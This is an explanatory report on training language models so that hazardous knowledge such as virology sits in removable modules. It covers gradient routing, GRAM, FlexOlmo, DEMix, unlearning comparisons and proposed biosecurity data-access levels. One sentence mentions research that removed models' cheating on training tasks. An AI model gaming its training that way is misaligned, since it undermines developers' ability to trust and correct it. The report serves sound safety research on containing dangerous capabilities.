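Yang and colleagues give an example of their model comparing one author's views on dentistry and on a film, which came from two separate articles. None of the rewritten passages covered both articles, so the example shows that a model can sometimes combine facts it learned late in training, but they didn't measure how often.

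The 2026 experiments with software tools come closer to practical work. The adapted models planned how to use a set of tools without seeing the tools' descriptions, and they did better than the original models, which had the descriptions in the prompt. So the adapters taught more than isolated facts. But choosing among known tools is much easier than diagnosing a failed experiment, where the model may not know which facts are relevant.

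A developer could teach the facts first and then have the specialist practise on expert problems through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full training when models practised mathematics this way. Each attempt yields only about one bit of information (whether the answer was right), so the adapter needs little capacity. A program can check a mathematical answer instantly and can often test whether software works. In virology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, so the developer would have to rely on past results or expert judgement and would have far fewer problems for the specialist to practise on.

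## How can one training run put hazardous knowledge into a removable module?

With branching, the specialist learns virology only after the filtered model has learned nearly everything else. A developer could instead include the virology papers from the start and control which weights they update, so that the knowledge ends up in an auxiliary module. The specialist and public models would then come from one training run and share almost all their weights.

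Ordinary training doesn't put hazardous knowledge into a removable module, because every batch of text changes nearly every weight a little. By the end, what the model learned from virology papers is stored in the same weights as grammar, chemistry and everything else, so nobody can identify which part to remove.

### Deciding which weights may learn

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the training program works back from the loss through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight. The gradient is a number that determines how the program will change that weight.

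Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed changing only the backward pass. The developer labels some of the text by subject, and the label determines which parts of the network the gradients can reach. Normally, for each value v inside the network, the program adds up the effects that v has on the loss through every later value u that depends on it directly. Gradient routing puts a number α in front of each term:

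routed gradient at v = Σ α × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting an α to 0 blocks the gradient along that path. The developer can choose different values for different documents or even different words. The forward pass stays the same, so the model can use all its weights to predict a virology sentence, regardless of which ones that sentence is allowed to update.

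Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small test on handwritten digits. One network compressed each image into 32 numbers, and another redrew the image from them. During training, the digits 0 to 4 were routed to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty that discouraged large values. The researchers then trained a separate network to redraw every digit from the second half alone. It redrew 5 to 9 properly but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't separate the digits this well. Even a network that has seen only half of the digits learns a compression that also works for the others.

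### Expand, route, ablate

For their language experiments, Cloud and colleagues began with a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of simple children's stories. They treated forests as the hazardous subject, so any story containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland" counted as restricted. These stories made up a fifth of the training data. They call their procedure expand, route, ablate.

The model was expanded by adding neurons with random starting weights to certain layers. In the earlier picture of an MLP block as a lookup table, each new neuron adds one row to K and a matching row to V.

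They then trained the whole model from scratch, applying the routing throughout. All the weights learned as usual from a story about a lost kitten. When the story was about a girl in a forest, the new neurons still learned normally, but the original neurons in the expanded layers learned little or nothing from selected words. Their learning rate on those words could even be negative, which pushed them away from predicting the words.

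After training, the researchers deleted the new neurons. This also did some damage to the rest of the model, so they trained it for a few more steps on ordinary stories to repair it.

The procedure made the model worse at forest stories but also at ordinary ones, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text. When every forest story had a label, and after adjusting for the model's general decline, they found the removal no harder to reverse than removal by RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also tested. Gradient routing did better when many labels were missing.

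They also tried it on virology, with a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 words and word pieces, including "virus", "RNA", "antibodies" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on the WMDP biology papers by 1.69, but raised the loss on general web text more, by 1.94.

A short repair on web text fixed most of this. After 20 further training steps on two of the biology papers, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The biology figure was still 0.17 when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words, so the neurons had held more than those words.

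The repair that the public version needs would change the weights it is supposed to share with the specialist, so the developer would again have two sets of weights to test and serve.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which blocks gradients at a different point. Cloud and colleagues' earlier method blocked them at the outputs of neurons. That method also stops the signal from passing back through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients of weights that are supposed to learn. It also lets the weights that carry a neuron's output onward learn from the restricted text.

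For text labelled as restricted, Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally, then set those of the general weights to zero just before the update. This text therefore can't change the general weights, and the weights reserved for the restricted subject get an undistorted gradient. They do this in every layer, and reserve attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) as well as MLP neurons.

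The method also switches off the reserved weights during the forward pass when the text is clearly general, so the rest of the model is trained to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model in the ordinary way. At the end of training, the method sets the reserved weights to zero.

They tested this by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the text. They treated a tenth of the remaining text as clearly general, and the model trained without the reserved weights only on that tenth.

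Without its biology weights, the model did about as well on general topics as an ordinary model with 5 or 6 percent less training. For a frontier run costing $490 million, the same penalty would equal about $25 million to $29 million of training, far less than the cost of a second run. Nobody knows whether the penalty would stay the same at that scale, since a frontier model is thousands of times larger than the one tested.

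Shilov and colleagues point out that one such run produces two models, a knowledgeable one before removal and a safer one after it. They also cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well from later fine-tuning than from pretraining, which would favour this approach over branching. But their experiments used a single removable region. A developer who wanted to give virologists only the virology knowledge and security researchers only the security knowledge would need a separate region for each subject.

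### One core and several modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, for several subjects at once. Every layer has one large MLP block, the core, and a much smaller MLP block for each restricted subject. The layer adds together the outputs of whichever blocks are active:

layer output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

E₁ is the core, which is always active. The other blocks are the auxiliary modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In the lookup-table picture, a module adds rows to K and V, and switching it off removes them from the calculation. Attention and the model's other shared parts belong to the core, so GRAM, unlike Shilov and colleagues' method, has no removable attention heads.

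In an earlier version of the work, Roland and colleagues called the method a gradient-routed mixture of experts. A standard mixture of experts has a trained router that picks a few blocks for each token. Instead of a router, GRAM uses the label on the text to determine which modules are active during training, and the developer chooses them afterwards.

Their 800-million-parameter model had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. On most batches of ordinary web text, only the core makes predictions and learns from them. On a fifth of these batches, the training program also switches on a randomly chosen module, and both the core and that module learn. This trains the core to handle ordinary text equally well with a module on or off, and it replaces the repair step that Cloud and colleagues needed.

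When a batch consists of virology papers, the core and the virology module are active, while the other three modules stay off and are not updated. Each layer adds the core's output to the module's, so the core can supply grammar and general science and the module can contribute whatever is missing. The virology module's weights update on every one of these batches. The core's weights update on only a random half of them and are frozen for the rest. When the core is frozen, gradients still pass through it to reach the virology module's weights in earlier layers.

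The module therefore gets more training on virology than the core does. As the module improves, the loss on virology falls, leaving less for the core to learn. Cloud and colleagues call a similar effect "absorption" and use it to explain why routing still works when some labels are missing.

A weight can keep moving even when its current gradient is zero, because common optimisers (the parts of training programs that update the weights) use a running average of each weight's past gradients. To keep weights frozen, Roland and colleagues use one optimiser for the core and one for each module, and run only those whose weights should change.

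Another problem comes from the way large-scale training groups text. To save memory, the program splits a large batch into small ones, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. If virology and web text are in the same large batch, the virology module's total can include gradients from the web text. Since restricted text made up only 1 percent of the data, the web-text gradients could easily outweigh those the module was supposed to learn from.

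A later version of the code freezes each module during the small batches that shouldn't train it. In a single test with a 200-million-parameter model, this raised the compute ratio on restricted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 when their modules were on and hardly changed it when they were off. The team trained the 800-million-parameter model with the older code and compensated by sampling virology at three times its share of the data. They now think the newer code would make this unnecessary.

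### How much should the core learn from restricted text?

Auxiliary spread is the share of restricted batches that update the core. Roland and colleagues varied it on the children's stories from their small experiment, where four story topics stood in for restricted subjects. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means the model did as well as one trained normally on everything. The middle row comes from their main story experiment, which otherwise used the same settings.

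| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Restricted topics, module on | Restricted topics, module off | Module off, after fine-tuning on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With the spread at 0, the core never learns from restricted stories. This gives the cleanest removal, but the specialist is worse at its own subject, and both versions lose some general ability because the core has learned from less text. At 1, the core learns from every restricted story. The specialist does better than the baseline, but the public version keeps much more knowledge of the restricted topic, and a little fine-tuning brings back nearly all of it. Even then, the score drops from 1.04 to 0.89 when the module is switched off, so the module still holds part of the knowledge.

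Anthropic simplifies the method in its summary of the research, describing the general-purpose weights as "temporarily frozen" when the model trains on dual-use text, with only the matching module learning. That corresponds to an auxiliary spread of 0. The main experiments used 0.3 for the stories and 0.5 for virology and the other real subjects, so the general-purpose weights did learn from some of the restricted batches. Roland and colleagues say in their own shorter account that they update these weights less often and sometimes freeze them entirely.

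The difference matters to a developer who wants to be able to say that the public model never learned from hazardous text. With filtering, this is true of everything the filter caught. With GRAM at a spread of 0.5, half of the virology batches change the weights that the public version uses. Those weights may end up holding little virology, and in the team's tests the public version scored about as low on it as a filtered model. But the developer then has to rely on measurements of what those weights learned, not on a record of what they were trained on. Setting the spread to 0 would make the claim true again for all correctly labelled text, with the drawback shown in the first row of the table.

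### Keeping both versions equally good

Core robustness, the share of general batches on which a random module is also active, affects capability parity most directly. Roland and colleagues also tested this on the stories, with auxiliary spread at 0.3.

At 0, no module ever takes part in training on general stories. The public version, with every module off, then scores 0.98 on those stories, but turning on one module lowers the score to 0.87, because the module's output mostly interferes on text it was never trained on. A laboratory that turned on a module for its restricted subject would therefore get a model that is somewhat worse at everything else.

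Between 0.4 and 0.8, both versions score about 0.93. They match because the developer makes the public version slightly worse than it could have been.

When core robustness is 1, some module is active on every general batch, so the core is never trained alone. It comes to depend on the modules, and the public version's score falls to 0.79. Modules also become less specialised as core robustness rises. The score on a restricted topic with its module on falls from 1.05 when core robustness is 0 to 0.92 when it is 1.

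The 800-million-parameter model used a core robustness of 0.2. With four modules, each was active on about 5 percent of general batches, or roughly 800 million tokens. The virology module trained on only about 120 million tokens of virology, even with the extra sampling. It therefore trained mostly on general text, which may be why it didn't interfere with ordinary work. Roland and colleagues found that this model's compute ratio on general text stayed at about 1 whether a module was on or off.

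This result is better than the one from the stories, and it comes from a larger model and more realistic data. The team recommends an auxiliary spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2 to 0.5, based on sweeps with a 26-million-parameter story model. A frontier developer would probably have to search for good values again, using trial runs at several sizes.

### Sixteen versions from four modules

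Each of a GRAM model's four modules can be on or off, so one model covers all 16 capability profiles. The public version has all four off, the biosecurity laboratory's version has only virology on, and a security company's version has only cybersecurity on. An institute that studies attacks on laboratory computers might have both on. A fifth subject would double the profiles to 32 without another training run.

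During training, no more than one module was active at a time, so it wasn't obvious that several would work together. Roland and colleagues turned on all four and found that the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone. They didn't expect this and don't have a clear explanation for it. In an experiment on stories, they increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text fixed. Scores on general stories stayed at about 0.88. With the modules off, scores on the restricted topics rose slightly, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

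In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has two 1,600-by-640 weight matrices in each of 24 layers, or 49.2 million parameters in total. One active module adds about 6 percent to the model's size, and all four add 197 million parameters, or about 25 percent. The modules increase training computation by only 1 to 2 percent, estimated from parameter counts, because they are off for most batches. The researchers shortened training slightly to keep total computing the same as the baseline's.

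Where the modules are stored affects security. If the same servers handle both the public and the laboratory, the virology module is in memory with the core, and only the access system keeps it off for the public. An intruder who copied everything on those servers would have the specialist model. If the developer deletes the module from the public servers, an intruder there gets only the core, but the laboratory needs its own servers. For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the modules before publishing.

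A module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they gradually raised that number, the compute ratio for virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while the ratio on general text stayed flat. They suggest this could suit users who need only partial access. However, turning a module down probably weakens both the routine vaccine science and the dangerous details. A developer who wanted to share the vaccine science but withhold the dangerous details would need a separate module for each, and labels that tell them apart.

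### Removing one article at a time

A developer might want to remove something much narrower than virology, such as a single document. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. Giving every article its own module would have made the model impossibly large, so they let articles share neurons.

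Each MLP block has 500 backbone neurons, which are active for every article, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Each article uses 100 of the sinks. A pseudo-random number generator picks them using the article's title as its starting value, so the same title always gives the same 100. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average (100 × 100 ÷ 8,000), and there are far more possible combinations of sinks than articles.

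Facts specific to an article go mostly into that article's sinks, without anyone having to label them. The backbone trains on every article, so whatever it begins to learn from one is soon disturbed by training on millions of others. An article's sinks are active much less often and get less interference, so they learn its particular facts first. The loss on those facts is then low, so the backbone learns little about them. Facts that appear in many articles still accumulate in the backbone.

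To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. They then compared the probability the model gave the correct answer to a question with the probabilities it gave several plausible wrong answers. For facts found only in the removed article, the model mostly stopped giving the correct answer a higher probability. It still did so for facts that also appeared elsewhere. These results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article.

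Treating each article as a separate source is useful if a publisher asks a developer to withdraw one, but it would be a poor way to remove virology. Important facts about viruses appear in hundreds of papers, so they would end up in the backbone, where nobody can switch them off. Ghosal and colleagues also treated a whole collection, the Harry Potter books, as one source, and a developer could do the same with all its virology papers. The result would be closer to GRAM, except that the backbone would still learn from every virology batch. Roland and colleagues think that limiting how often restricted text updates the shared weights may give better isolation, but they didn't test the two methods side by side.

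A system using GRAM can choose which modules to switch on based only on who the user is, because a virologist's module can stay on for every request. With separate sinks for each article, the system must identify which article a question is about before it can switch on the right sinks.

### From experiment to product

When Anthropic described GRAM in July 2026, no production Claude model used it, and the company was not sure one ever would. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since used gradient routing with adapters on finished models of up to 32 billion parameters. They used it to remove unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on training tasks, rather than knowledge.

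Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. The training program has to track the label of every batch and freeze the right weights thousands of times an hour across a very large cluster. The team also lists how to teach a GRAM model to follow instructions as an open problem. A developer would have to decide which modules to leave on during post-training. Turning them all off might mean the virology module doesn't work well with the finished assistant, while leaving them on might let the core learn some of the restricted subject from the model's own answers.

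GRAM also requires the developer to set up the modules and label the text before pretraining begins. If a subject starts to look dangerous only after the model is finished, it has no module, and the model's knowledge of it is spread through the core.

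## Can a module be trained separately on restricted data and added later?

A developer can't add a GRAM module to a finished model. This could be a problem because the best virology data may belong to an institute that isn't allowed to share it. Several research groups have tried training a module separately and attaching it to an existing model. Their designs build on the mixture of experts, in which each "expert" is a block of weights.

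### Why an ordinary expert can't simply be deleted

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLP blocks (the experts) where an ordinary transformer has one. A small matrix called the router scores every expert for the current token and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer adds their outputs together:

layer output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

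Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ is its probability. OLMoE, an open model described in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026), has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. Using only some of the experts lets a model have far more weights than it uses for any one token.

The router chooses among those experts separately for each token and learns to sort tokens mostly by grammar, so there is unlikely to be a single virology expert that a developer could delete. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels one OLMoE expert as handling punctuation in statistics and phone numbers, another as handling prepositions and articles, and a third as handling fragments of web addresses and surnames. Sentences about herpes and sentences about football both contain prepositions, so both would use the second of these. Developers also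 usually add a penalty during training that pushes the router to use all experts about equally, which makes it harder for a rare subject to have its own expert.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) measured how widely an ordinary mixture-of-experts model spreads its knowledge of a subject across its experts. For each of several subjects, such as mathematics or biology, they kept only the quarter of the experts that mattered most. Scores on those subjects still fell by about 10 percentage points, so much of what the model needed was in the experts they removed.

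### Assigning experts to subjects

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router with labels for the collection each text came from. They trained on eight collections, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments, and gave each its own expert in every layer. During training, every token of a medical paper went to the medical expert. For text of unknown origin, the model estimates from the words so far how likely the text is to belong to each collection, and mixes the experts in those proportions.

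The researchers then switched experts off and compared the results with models retrained without the matching collection. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. On medical papers, their smallest model scored 12.4 with the medical expert on and 18.6 with it off, while a model trained without the medical collection scored 21.9. By this measure, switching off the expert removed about two-thirds of the benefit of training on those papers. The remaining benefit probably came from the attention layers and other shared weights, which had learned from all eight collections. Gururangan and colleagues therefore warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's collection.

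The researchers could also add an expert later. They copied the existing expert closest to the new subject and trained only the copy, freezing everything else so that the new training couldn't erase what the model had already learned. For COVID-19 research papers, they started from the medical expert, and the result was better than continuing to train all of an ordinary model.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) started from a finished model, Llama 2 7B, and trained separate copies on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then turned the MLP blocks of the copies and the original into the experts of one combined model, and averaged the remaining weights, such as those in the attention layers. They trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens, mainly so that the router could learn which expert to use. The combined model averaged 47.9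 across their tests, compared with 40.7 for the original.

That last step is a problem for restricted data because someone has to gather all the data in one place, and every part of the model can then learn from it. The experts also stopped matching their subjects closely. In the standard version, the code expert became the most heavily used expert for both mathematics and code, so deleting the mathematics expert would probably have left a good deal of mathematical ability in the model. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that freezing the experts during the joint training made little difference to the scores, which suggested that further training of the experts was hardly necessary.

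### How FlexOlmo adds an expert

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) dropped the joint training. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to let organisations such as hospitals contribute to a model without handing over their records.

Each data owner starts with the same public model and copies the MLP block in every layer, so that each layer has two experts. The owner freezes the original expert and the attention layers, and trains only the copy on its own data. The public expert stays active during training, so the new expert learns to work with it. Experts from different owners can then work together because they were all trained alongside the same frozen expert. In a trial with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with this procedure, 38.8 for a version that left it out, and 36.9 for the public model.

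The router also has to work without joint training. It is a matrix with one row per expert, and an expert's score for a token is the product of its row with x, the vector for the text so far. Each owner sets its row to the average embedding of its own documents (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning), then trains the row along with the expert. The public expert's row stays fixed. Joining the experts just means stacking the rows:

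router = [r_public, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ]

During training, the router compares each new expert only with the public one, so the scores of two new experts may not be comparable. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a little from every new expert's score, so that the router uses a new expert only when it fits clearly better than the public one. Owners can also improve the router afterwards by tuning it on public documents that resemble their private ones. The operator can remove an expert without further training by deleting its blocks and its row in the router.

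The researchers tested the design with a public model of 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of web text. They used seven other collections to stand in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. It uses four experts for each token, so only 20 billion parameters are active at a time.

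| Test | Public model | Full copy trained only on the matching collection | FlexOlmo, all experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | n/a | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | n/a | 52.4 |

Branching a model without rehearsal can reduce its general knowledge. The full copy trained on code gained 20 points on code, but its MMLU score fell from 55.9 to 29.5. FlexOlmo gained slightly less on code and lost nothing on MMLU, because it kept the public expert.

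Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41 percent over the public model, though the average scores in their two main comparisons rose by 30 and 24 percent. In the four-expert trial, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than a mixture of experts trained on all the data together with the same amount of computing (47.8 against 46.3). Training on all the data together with twice the computing reached 51.5, so keeping the collections apart lowers the score, but not by much.

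### Leaving data out is not the same as leaving a subject out

Shi and colleagues tested removal by leaving out the news expert. The score on news writing fell, and other scores hardly changed. This was an easy case because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing without that expert, less than five points below the full model. Removing the mathematics expert would have been more informative.

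The stronger argument is that this design never changes the public model's weights, so removing all the added experts restores exactly the model the developer started with. This isn't true of DEMix, or of GRAM with the settings Roland and colleagues used for virology, because both train the shared weights on some of the restricted text.

Shi and colleagues were concerned with data owners' rights, so they tested whether an attacker could recover private documents. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced what followed. At least one attempt did for 0.7 percent of documents with the mathematics expert included, and for 0.1 percent with a public model not trained on them. They recommend extra privacy protection during training for owners with sensitive records.

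FlexOlmo doesn't test whether fine-tuning the public version could restore a missing expert's knowledge, which is the question that matters for hazardous knowledge. The design answers only part of that question. Once every expert is gone, the model should resist relearning exactly as well as the original public model does. If the developer had filtered virology out of that model's training text, the results of O'Brien and colleagues for filtered models should apply, but FlexOlmo's public model had no such filter.

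The guarantee also covers only particular documents, not all of the model's knowledge of a subject. The removable articles of Ghosal and colleagues have the same limit. FlexOlmo's academic expert was trained on open-access papers, which probably include some virology, so the public model could still contain virology knowledge after a developer removed a dedicated virology expert. Every expert that remains in the public model would need its own filter.

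### What later designs improved

*FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps the public expert at full size but allows the added experts to be low-rank, much like LoRA adapters, and each can have a different rank. This matters because each expert in FlexOlmo adds about 4.3 billion parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model (about 30 billion for seven experts), whereas one GRAM module adds about 6 percent to the size of its model.

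FlexOlmo also covered only pretraining, so it didn't produce an assistant. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) applied post-training to separately trained experts and found that freezing all the shared weights no longer worked. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with those weights frozen, hardly better than with no tool training, and 46.4 when its input and output layers were also trained. Tool use involves special tokens that the frozen layers had never learned.

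They therefore freeze the shared weights during mid-training, unfreeze the input and output layers when the expert learns from example answers, and unfreeze everything during reinforcement learning. Afterwards they average the shared weights of the different experts and train a new router on a small sample of data from every subject. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the combined model scored 49.1 overall. Repeating post-training on all the subjects together gave 47.8, and repeating mid-training as well gave 50.5. When they replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose by 16.5 points and no other score changed by more than 2 points.

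The improvement makes access control harder, because the averaged weights have learned from every expert's data and deleting an expert from the combined model no longer restores the original. A developer could still serve the public with the original weights, but would then have to run two models. The combined model also fell a little short of parity. Its chat score was 38.7, compared with 48.9 for the model that Morrison and colleagues started with, though its knowledge and reasoning scores stayed about the same.

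Wang and colleagues built EMO so that its experts would specialise by subject without labels. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, but the experts used for all the tokens in a document must come from the same pool of perhaps 32. Because a document usually sticks to one subject, the pools come to specialise in subjects such as health or politics. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of EMO's experts lowered scores by about 1 point, while an ordinary mixture of experts lost 10 points.

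The paper suggests that a developer could expose biomedical knowledge only under certain conditions, but leaves this to future work. Its experiments show that a small set of experts is enough for a subject. Withholding that set would remove the subject only if the other experts were bad at it, which the experiments didn't test. Some of the same knowledge could easily be in several sets of experts, or in the attention layers and the one expert that is always active.

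### A virology expert that stays on the premises

Suppose a biosecurity institute has unpublished virology data that may not leave its buildings, and a developer has released a filtered model with open weights. The institute copies the model onto its own machines, adds a second expert to each layer and trains it on the restricted data. Because the institute adds only one expert per layer, it has no separately trained experts to merge afterward. The model with both experts is the specialist model, and the public continues to use the developer's original.

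Training an expert would be affordable for a model of FlexOlmo's size. The public model took three days to train on 512 H100 chips, or about $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. An expert trains on a twentieth as many tokens, so it would cost less than $10,000 even if running two experts side by side doubled the computing per token. In the same proportions, an expert for a model that cost $490 million to train would cost $25 million to $49 million.

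The institute may not have enough text, though. FlexOlmo's smallest collection, the mathematics, had roughly 17 billion tokens, which the expert went through three times. That is over 100 times as much text as in the virology papers O'Brien and colleagues collected. FlexOlmo is therefore no evidence that an expert with 4.3 billion parameters can learn well from a small archive. The institute could expand its archive on its own premises with Yang and colleagues' rewriting method, or train a smaller, low-rank expert.

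The institute would have to retrain its expert whenever the developer updated the public model, just as it would with a LoRA adapter. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own design.

This arrangement is much harder with closed weights, because the institute needs the public model to train its expert beside it. The developer would have to send the weights, its most valuable asset, to the institute, or the institute would have to send its trained expert to the developer. FlexOlmo assumes that owners will share the trained expert as long as they keep the data. That assumption is odd for hazardous subjects, because anyone who holds the expert has much of what made the data dangerous.

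### Which data would stay behind the door, and who would decide?

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose rules that sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Kind of data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs |
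| BDL-2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a specific use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from families that could cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance |

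For BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, where they bring their code to the data and only checked outputs may leave. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to health records this way, though Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody has shown that such environments work for large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar anyone from taking out the raw weights of a model trained on high-hazard data. Under that rule, the institute could train its virology expert and let approved staff use it on site, but couldn't send it to a developer or another laboratory. Special hardware can hide data even from a computer's administrators, which might eventually let a developer and an institute combine their weights without either seeing the other's. But Bloomfield and colleagues warn that hiding sensitive data reliably throughout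 a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the scientist in charge of a project classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple official tool. A committee at the institution or in the region would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with members from biology, AI, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a separate body. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want funding agencies to make these decisions, because an agency that pays for research may not be objective about its risks. They would apply the rules to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants, and would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because that is when fast sharing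 matters most.

This is a proposal written mainly for the United States, and its scientific basis is still thin. The evidence that withholding viral data weakens a model comes from protein and genome models such as Evo 2, not from language models trained on papers. Evo 2 did poorly on human viruses when its developers left out the relevant genomes, and it improved after other researchers fine-tuned it on some of those genomes. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that some models predict a virus's fitness from its sequence alone. If that becomes common, withholding laboratory measurements would give less protection than the levels are meant to provide.

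The proposal covers only newly created data. The published papers that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out would remain open to everyone, so a developer would still have to decide which of them to use in training its public model.

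## How do the options compare in a direct test?

The evidence so far comes from separate studies with different models, subjects and tests, so it can't show which option works best. Roland and colleagues tested most of the options side by side. They trained separate models on filtered text, branched a filtered model using full copies and LoRA adapters, and used GRAM, their own method of routing each restricted subject into a removable module. They also tested post-hoc unlearning, which aims to remove the subjects from a finished model.

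Each method had to produce five versions of a model, one with none of four restricted subjects and four with one subject each. Filtering needed a full training run for every version, but the researchers gave each of the other methods the same total computing as a single run. Scores are compute ratios, measured against a baseline of the same size that trained on everything. A second, unfiltered run would produce this same baseline, so that option scores 1 on every subject by definition. A specialist that takes less computing is good if it scores close to 1. A public version should score close to 1 on general text and far below 1 on the missing subject.

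The unlearning method was MaxEnt, developed by other researchers. It trains the finished baseline on the unwanted subject to make its predictions as uncertain as possible, spreading the probability over many tokens instead of favouring the right one. It also trains on other text to preserve the rest of the model's abilities. To make the comparison fair, the team ran MaxEnt for 2,000 steps on each version and searched for the best settings each time.

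### Six methods on children's stories

The first comparison used 26-million-parameter models and about 2 million synthetic children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. The four restricted topics were the first in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The researchers repeated every training run three times. They then tried to restore each missing topic by fine-tuning on 128 passages about it (roughly 33,000 tokens).

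| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic left out | Topic left out, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

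GRAM scored within about 0.02 of separate filtering in every column, which is inside the margin of error. It also matched filtering on each topic, according to the fuller figures on Roland and colleagues' project page. A model trained without any of the four topics scored 0.64 on deadlines and 0.90 on bygone eras, while GRAM with every module off scored 0.61 and 0.90. Neither method removed much of the ability to predict a story set in the past, presumably because the model learns most of it from other stories.

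The topic of aliens was easier to remove. One test prompt described a character who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The baseline continued with a spaceship landing in the yard. The filtered model without alien stories and the GRAM model without its alien module both wrote about robots instead.

LoRA branching scored lower than GRAM on the removed topics (0.69 compared with 0.77) and stayed lower after fine-tuning, probably because the branched model was weaker at stories in general rather than because the method removed the topics more thoroughly. It also did worse on general stories. The separately filtered models had never trained on the removed topics either, and they scored 0.78. The branched model can hardly have known less about aliens, for example, than a model that had read nothing about them.

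The fixed training budget would explain this weakness, because it had to cover the shared base and all four branches. Each branch trained on two batches of general stories for every restricted one. If the 48 topics are about equally common, the four branches together used about a quarter of the budget, leaving three-quarters for the base. Each finished version would then have trained on about 81 percent as much text as the baseline. A developer who had already fully trained a public model would add the branch using extra compute, so the public model's training would not be reduced.

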